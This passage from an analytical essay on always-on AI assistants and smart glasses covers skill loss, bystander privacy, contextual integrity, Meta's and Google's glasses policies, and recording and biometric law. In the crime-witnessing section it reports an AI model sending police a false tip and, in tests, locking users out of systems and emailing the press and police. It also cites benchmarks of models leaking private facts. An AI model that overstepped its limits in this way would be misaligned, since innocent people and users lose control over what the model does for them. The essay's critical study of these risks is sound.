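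Whether experts lose skills they already have is much less certain. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A study by Budzyń and colleagues, summarized by the American College of Gastroenterology (2025), followed 19 doctors with an average of 28 years' experience. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of examinations before their clinics introduced AI that highlights suspicious tissue, and in 22.4 percent of the examinations they did without the AI afterwards. The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

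This compares the doctors with their own past, not with doctors who never had AI, so anything else that changed could explain the drop. The two groups of patients differed, and one outside expert told Ynetnews that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may just have been busier. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that other measures, including adenomas per examination, didn't fall significantly.

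A larger study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), found no decline over time in detection without the AI among 4,712 matched patients. It tracked results from 2021 to 2023 at a single hospital that put the AI in half of its examination rooms. Doctors who had been good at detection beforehand improved faster than the others. This study was also observational. Regular work in the rooms without AI may have kept the doctors in practice, which would fit both studies' results.

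### The case for relying on help

*Who's in Charge?* doesn't consider someone disempowered if they can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. On its definition, losing a skill is disempowering only if the person needs it to see the world accurately, sense what they value or act accordingly. Depending on an expert isn't a failing either. Doctors have great influence over what their patients believe and which treatments they can get. The medical profession has responded with ethical training and rules about patients' autonomy, and patients still rely on doctors for treatment.

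The evidence of harm is also weak compared with the evidence of benefit. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* concludes that people working with AI are often more capable than people alone, and weighs the few small or disputed findings of lost skill against a large body of contrary evidence from earlier technologies. Someone who always gets help with difficult emails may still be better off if they write better ones and keep more friends.

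The comparison with GPS works less well for decisions. A navigation device doesn't suggest where to go, but a personal assistant may. A user who has stopped forming their own view has nothing to compare its suggestion with. Doctors also have professional duties that providers of assistants mostly don't have yet.

An assistant could also strengthen the user's control over their own goals by tracking their progress. The user who wanted to learn the piano might guess that they had practiced on half the evenings in March, when the assistant recorded only six. Seeing the record could prompt them to practice more or help them realize that they no longer care about the piano, and either way the choice remains theirs. The trials above didn't test this kind of tracking. Keeping count could also distort the goal a little, because an assistant can count evenings at the piano more easily than it can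 judge the playing, and the user may start practicing to raise the count.

Help could also depend on which skills the user wants to keep or learn. An assistant might book hotels without comment but offer only hints when the user is learning Spanish. The user would have to tell it which skills matter to them, since Coco's training did nothing for the simulated user who wanted to learn. The user could also borrow an idea from the hospital with AI in half its rooms and plan the dinners alone one week in four. That would keep them in practice and show them how much they could still do without help.

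## Privacy for the user and for the people in view

The user at least chose the assistant. A friend who comes to dinner didn't, and the microphone records them all the same.

Some people argue that the user's consent can never be enough, because consent waives only the claims of the person who gives it. A user can agree to have their own sleep, spending and quarrels recorded, but they can't consent for a friend whose illness is also recorded, even if they have read the settings carefully.

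The user cannot get permission from everyone in view. *Wyden, Merkley Demand Transparency from Meta on Facial Recognition Technology*, a release from Senator Merkley's office, points out that a wearer passes hundreds or even thousands of people in a day. Asking 500 of them, at five seconds each, would take about 42 minutes, and they would have to answer without knowing what the assistant might infer. In Public Citizen's *Meta Must Put Consent Before AI Data Collection* (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups argues that bystanders often have no meaningful opportunity to consent.

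Telling people about the camera doesn't give them much of a choice. In KSL's *Google knows smart glasses have a privacy problem*, Juston Payne, a product director at Google, says an alert about nearby glasses can be "weirdly disempowering" because the person who gets it doesn't know what to do next. Someone may not feel safe asking a stranger to stop, and a worker may not want to confront their boss. Refusing to buy the glasses doesn't help either, because other people still wear them. Meta's manufacturing partner sold 7 million pairs in 2025.

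There are good reasons not to require permission for every glance. People have always watched, remembered and gossiped about each other, and a rule requiring everyone's consent would end street photography and stop a blind wearer from asking who is in the room. These reasons don't show that the user's permission is enough, because a rule could leave people free to look but restrict what happens to the information afterwards.

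Wearers and bystanders disagree about those restrictions. In *Mind the Gap*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 232 current or potential wearers and 293 bystanders in China about six situations. Bystanders wanted significantly more control over the sharing of their data, and more prior consent, than wearers were willing to offer. In sensitive places, 65 to 90 percent of bystanders said they would take some defensive action. They may do less in practice than they say in a survey, but the difference between the two groups is harder to dismiss.

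### What a friend said at dinner

In the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's account of privacy, contextual integrity, information remains subject to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. Nissenbaum describes a flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person it is about, the kind of information, and the terms on which it passes, which she calls the transmission principle. A flow violates privacy if it breaks the norms of the setting, even if the information was never secret.

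Suppose Ana tells the user over dinner that she is being treated for depression and will be away for part of March. The assistant hears this and saves a summary. Three weeks later, the user asks it to email the team about a March deadline, and the draft mentions that Ana will be away for treatment.

| Step | Who receives the information | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Ana tells the user | The user | Confidence between friends |
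| The microphone streams the conversation | The provider's computers | The provider's contract with the user |
| The assistant saves a summary | The assistant, for any later task | None that Ana knows of |
| The assistant writes the email | Ana's colleagues and manager | Ordinary office communication |

Every row is about Ana's health, and only the recipients and the terms change. The email would clearly wrong her, even though nobody has lied or stolen anything and the user has consented throughout. The middle rows are less clear, because Ana might accept a transcript that stays on the user's phone but object to one on a company's servers.

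Deleting the conversation would prevent the email, but also uses that Ana would welcome, such as reminding the user to call her before she leaves. Under contextual integrity, the reminder is acceptable but the email is not. To follow this principle, the assistant would have to store each fact with its source. When writing to the office, it could leave Ana out or first ask the user whether her colleagues already know the dates.

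The theory is less helpful where norms are missing. Wang and colleagues note that nobody has yet settled the transmission principles for cameras that capture everything. Existing norms can also be bad, such as a family's understanding that nobody mentions an uncle's violence. Nissenbaum presumes in favor of established norms, but a new practice can override them if it better serves the purposes and values of the setting. Applying that test requires someone to decide what friendship or medicine is for, and a provider's designers have no special authority on that.

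### Serving one person and wronging another

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024), a report led by researchers at Google DeepMind, includes this concern in its definition of alignment, which covers four parties: the assistant, the user, the developer and society. An assistant is misaligned if it favors the developer in ways that harm the user, favors the user in ways that harm society, or restricts the user too much for society's sake.

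This conflicts with the simplest version of the assistance game, in which the user's goals alone determine the assistant's payoff, so harm to Ana counts only as much as the user minds it. Suppose the email is worth 1 to the user for the time it saves, and does 20 units of harm to Ana. If the user gives her interests a weight of 0.1, sending it scores 1 − 2 = −1, so the assistant doesn't send it. If a more careless user gives them a weight of 0.04, sending it scores 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so the assistant sends it. Learning the user's goals more accurately wouldn't prevent this, because the low weight is part of those goals.

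Even if designers gave Ana's interests more weight, an assistant would still betray her confidence when doing so was convenient enough. A limit on what the assistant may do for its user fits the case better. Lawyers, for example, owe their clients loyalty but may not lie to a court for them. But the provider would normally write the limits, and a user may not be able to trust an assistant that has many duties to other people.

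### If the assistant witnesses a crime

That tension is sharpest when the assistant sees what looks like a crime. It could call the police by itself, tell the user, or do nothing.

Errors make the first option dangerous. Suppose 5 million assistants are running and one in 100,000 is present at a serious crime on a given day, for a total of 50 crimes. A detector that catches 90 percent of them and raises a false alarm for one assistant in 10,000 would send 45 correct reports and about 500 false ones. The false ones might come from a film, a rough game or a joke, and each could bring armed police to somebody's door. Claude Haiku 4.5 has already sent the Philadelphia police one false tip. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 also describes tests in which the model, given broad powers and told to take initiative, locked users out of systems or emailed the press and police about apparent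 wrongdoing.

Better detection would weaken this objection. With one false alarm per 10 million assistants, there would be only one false report every other day alongside the same 45 correct ones. The objection to surveillance would remain, because every pair of glasses would report people to whatever government was in power, under whatever laws it had. People with good reason to fear the police would avoid anyone wearing the glasses, including those who might have helped them.

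A sensible default is for the assistant to tell the user what it noticed, offer to call for help, and refuse to help the user commit or conceal a crime. This works when the user is the victim or sees a stranger collapse after an attack, but not when the user is the attacker, because telling the attacker does nothing to protect the person in danger. A provider could make an exception for an immediate threat to life, as many professional codes of confidentiality do. If it does, it should publish the rule, because the people who live with the user need to know it as much as the user does.

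### What Meta's glasses record

According to Meta's *Bystander Privacy* (2025), a light on newer models signals when the wearer saves or streams photos and video. It stays off when the camera only helps the AI answer a question, such as what is on a menu. Meta argues that people would stop noticing a light that blinked during every AI interaction. It promises other protections for those interactions, such as removing key identifying information.

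The distinction makes less sense if the company keeps pictures taken to answer a wearer's question. In an October 2026 letter, Senators Ron Wyden and Edward Markey wrote that Meta's own disclosures confirm that it may do so and may train AI on the pictures, with the help of human reviewers, as Cole (2026) reports in *Senators Demand Meta Answer for 'Pervert Glasses' Following 404 Media Investigation*. A bystander may therefore see no light exactly when the picture goes to a company instead of to the wearer's photo album.

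Swedish journalists reported in March that data labelers in Kenya had been viewing uncensored footage from the glasses, some of it sexual. Meta ended its contract with those workers less than two months later, and more than 70 people have sued over the exposure of their intimate images. Wearers can also threaten the privacy of the people they film. Cole describes men who filmed massage parlor workers while soliciting them for sex, and men who stalked a woman at work after a video of her appeared online with her phone number.

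Meta says that photos and videos stay private unless the wearer shares them, and that contractors may sometimes review material shared with its AI, after filtering to remove identifying information (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses*). In September, the company said it would stop training on visual data from the glasses if the wearer opts out (Bell, 2026, *Meta will stop training its AI on 'visual data'*). The setting doesn't cover voice interactions, which Meta still keeps (Komando, 2026, *Smart glasses may be feeding your face to AI*). Only the wearer controls the setting, so Ana can't opt out on somebody else's phone. The senators asked Meta, among other questions, whether people the glasses have captured can have their data deleted, and gave it until November 25 to reply (Mangalam, 2026, *Senators send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks*).

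The Financial Times reported in July that Meta was testing "super-sensing" glasses, which would collect sound continuously and take a photo every few seconds so that the wearer could later ask about anything they had seen or heard. Quiroz-Gutierrez recounts that executives discussed leaving the light off while the feature was running, and that neither Meta nor the wearer would keep the raw recordings. Meta doesn't comment on prototypes. Discarding the recordings would protect Ana's voice and face, but the assistant must keep some information to answer later questions, and a one-line note about her treatment is enough to harm her.

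Meta's public statements about face recognition have differed from its software. In June, WIRED found code for a system called NameTag in a Meta app installed on more than 50 million phones. The system turned faces into biometric signatures, compared them with a database on the phone, and stored cropped pictures of the faces it didn't recognize. The Next Web's *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* reports that a Meta spokesman first said "the feature does not exist". The company removed nearly all the code a day after WIRED's report and then called the project "purely exploratory". It declined to say whether it had created the database of faces, or whether data about strangers would ever reach its servers.

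By then, three senators had asked Meta to explain by April 6 how it would obtain consent and handle biometric data, according to Biometric Update's *Senators press Meta on facial recognition plans for smart glasses*. In July, Meta's technology chief said the company was exploring several uses, including help for people with impaired vision (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses*). That use is a real benefit, and it could work with a list of friends who had agreed to be recognized, which wouldn't require storing strangers' faces.

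### What Google's protections leave uncovered

Google's glasses, made with Samsung, go on sale on December 10. Google announced their privacy protections in November, and Pogorelec (2026) describes them in *Google smart glasses privacy features cover wearers and the people around them*.

| Protection | What it does | What it leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Recording light | Turns on for photos and videos saved to the gallery; covering it should block capture | People who can't see the light or don't know what it means; questions to Gemini that save no photo |
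| Face redaction | Hides bystanders' faces before Gemini processes an image | Saved photos and videos; voices, clothes, name badges and documents |
| Data limits | Keep images from Gemini questions out of the user's history, AI training and ad targeting | What the user writes down or saves after hearing the answer |
| App rules | Ban real-time face identification and social live-streaming | A saved photo that the wearer later uploads to a face search site |
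| Terms of use | Wearers agree not to record people without permission; Google may disable the glasses of those who do | Violations that Google never learns of |

Google's limits on training go further than Meta's opt-out because they protect bystanders whatever settings the wearer chooses. Google also told CNN that it has no plans for face recognition. But Pogorelec points out that the glasses are so far only "designed to" detect tampering, redact faces and focus the microphones on the wearer's voice, and recommends testing these features before trusting them near sensitive material. The glasses don't yet use Google's protected environment for processing data in the cloud.

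Redacting Ana's face from images of the dinner also does little to protect her privacy if the user greets her by name and the microphone picks up her answer. The rules for one company's glasses don't cover everywhere the data goes. VisionClaw, for example, sends pictures from Meta's camera to Google's model through software that neither company wrote.

### The same dinner in four cities

In New York, the user can legally record the conversation with Ana. The federal Wiretap Act lets a participant in a conversation record it, unless they do so to commit a crime or a civil wrong, and New York also requires only one party's consent. If the user goes to the kitchen and knowingly leaves the glasses recording while Ana talks privately to another guest, no party to that conversation has consented, and the recording may be a crime. This situation will arise often with an assistant that is always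 on.

In Los Angeles, the user would also need Ana's consent to record their conversation. Section 632 of California's Penal Code requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent to being recorded, and people recorded illegally can sue for $5,000 per violation. A conversation isn't confidential if the speakers could reasonably expect others to overhear it, so Ana is more likely to be protected in a private dining room than in a crowded bar.

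It is less clear whether the company or the wearer would be liable, a question raised in MacRumors' *Meta's 'Super Sensing' Prototype Glasses Quietly Record Everything* (2026). One ruling on a different product suggests that the company could be. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), a federal court in California let a lawsuit proceed over Google software that listened to customer service calls. The judge reasoned that Google could count as an outside eavesdropper because it was capable of using the calls for its own purposes, such as improving its models, whether or not it had done so.

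In Chicago, the assistant's recognition of Ana's face matters more than the recording. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act exempts photographs but covers scans of "face geometry". Before collecting one, a company or an individual must inform the person in writing and get a written release. Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one, so scanning 20 dinner guests without asking could lead to $100,000 in claims. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a case under the Illinois law about its photo tagging. Texas has a similar law that only its attorney general can enforce, and Meta agreed in 2024 to pay the state $1.4 billion.

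Two rulings show how a provider might still avoid liability. In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that the Illinois law can protect people who never used Facebook, but that it didn't cover Meta's "face signatures" because they couldn't identify anyone. In *Barnett v. Apple* (2022), an Illinois court held that Apple didn't possess or collect face data that stayed on its customers' devices under their control. NameTag would also have kept its signatures on the phone. But Apple's customers had chosen to scan their own faces, and a court might treat a stranger's face differently.

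In Berlin, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to most handling of personal data, but Article 2 exempts what a person does "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". A private note about dinner probably qualifies, but the email to the office doesn't. Because the email concerns Ana's health, Article 9 forbids it without her explicit consent or another listed justification. The exemption is also narrower outdoors, where glasses worn on a walk film almost entirely public space. In *Ryneš* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice applied the same exemption in an earlier law to a man's security camera, which filmed his doorway and part of the public street. It held that the filming wasn't purely personal, even though he had installed the camera after attacks on his home.

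The exemption never covers the provider. Under Recital 18 of the GDPR, the regulation still applies to those who supply the means for household processing. In December 2025, the court held that body cameras worn by Stockholm's ticket inspectors collect data directly from the people they film, who must therefore get the essential information when they are filmed. The case concerned a transport company, but a provider that trains on what its customers' glasses record would have trouble showing that Ana got that information.

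### What models infer and what they give away

The wearer's face rarely appears in video from their own glasses, but this provides little anonymity. *EgoPrivacy* (2025) tested how well models could infer facts about the wearer from such video, including identity, gender, race and the kind of place they were in. General-purpose models were right about 70 to 80 percent of the time without special training. That is far above chance for picking the wearer out of many candidates, but less so for gender, which a guess would get right about half the time. Models have improved since, so current ones would probably score higher.

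Hiding bystanders' faces has a similar weakness. *Faceless Person Recognition* (2016) trained a system on a few labeled photos of each person, then obscured the heads in other photos. The system still recognized people much more often than chance from their bodies, clothes and surroundings. An assistant that sees the same colleagues every day would have many more examples of each person.

Continuous capture also makes small error rates matter. Suppose redaction works on 99 percent of the images that contain a face. If a wearer asks about a single picture, a bystander in it has a 1 percent chance of exposure. If the glasses take a picture every second while the bystander sits opposite for five minutes, redaction will fail on about three of the 300 pictures, and the chance of at least one failure is 95 percent. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but they would probably cluster,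 with redaction failing repeatedly for someone in profile or in dim light and never for someone else.

Researchers have measured failures like the dinner email more directly. *PrivacyLens* (2024) gave language models private information and a task such as writing a message. Even with instructions to protect privacy, GPT-4 leaked something sensitive in 26 percent of cases and Llama-3-70B in 39 percent. Those models are now old, but a later test found that leaks accumulate as a model does more tasks. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) gave models invented user profiles with more than 100 facts each, and tasks that required sharing some facts but made sharing others inappropriate. GPT-5 had wrongly disclosed 0.1 percent of the facts after one task and 9.6 percent after 40. The share reached 25.1 percent when the researchers ran each prompt five times, because the model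 leaked different facts on different runs.

That matters for an assistant that writes dozens of messages a week for years, since even a low rate of leaks per message can add up to a lot of disclosed information. Asking the models to be careful didn't solve the problem. They tended to share everything or nothing, and models with fewer leaks often did worse at the task. The profiles also contained only facts about the user. An assistant that overheard Ana would need to know who had told it something and on what terms, which is harder than recognizing that a diagnosis is sensitive.

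### Providers, courts and thieves

The risk to the user's own privacy depends on who gets the data. The provider receives them in the normal course of business, but its contract and the law limit what it may do with them. A court can compel either the provider or the user to hand them over. A thief disregards these legal limits and can get the data through a single security weakness.

Courts can override a user's privacy choices even when the provider objects. In May 2025, a judge in the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chat logs it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had chosen to delete, though those users weren't parties to the case. The obligation to keep new logs ended that September. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a federal judge in New York ruled that attorney–client privilege didn't protect a defendant's exchanges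 with Claude about his case. A divorce lawyer would also have good reason to request a year of an assistant's recordings from the family kitchen.

The risk from thieves depends on how much the assistant has collected in one place. In 2024, security researchers examined a preview of Recall, a Microsoft feature that regularly saves pictures of the user's screen. They found that it kept text from those pictures in a database that malicious software on the computer could read, and one of them published a tool that read it. Without Recall, a thief would have needed to watch the screen for months to get the same material. Microsoft postponed the release and added encryption.

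A measure that protects the user from one of the three may do nothing about the others:

| Measure | Provider | Court | Thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption on the way to the provider | No protection, since the provider decrypts the data | None | Protects data in transit |
| Processing and storage on the user's device | Strong, if nothing leaves the device | Weak, since a court can order the user to produce it | Depends on how well the user secures the device |
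| Deletion after a week | Limits later use, but not what a model has already learned | Strong, unless an order to preserve the data comes first | Limits the loss to a week |

Learning on the user's own computer, as Coco does, therefore mainly protects against the provider. Ana has a fourth exposure, to the user, who can search a year of her remarks after the two of them fall out. Of the measures in the table, only deletion after a week would help her with that, but it would also erase the reminder to call her in March.
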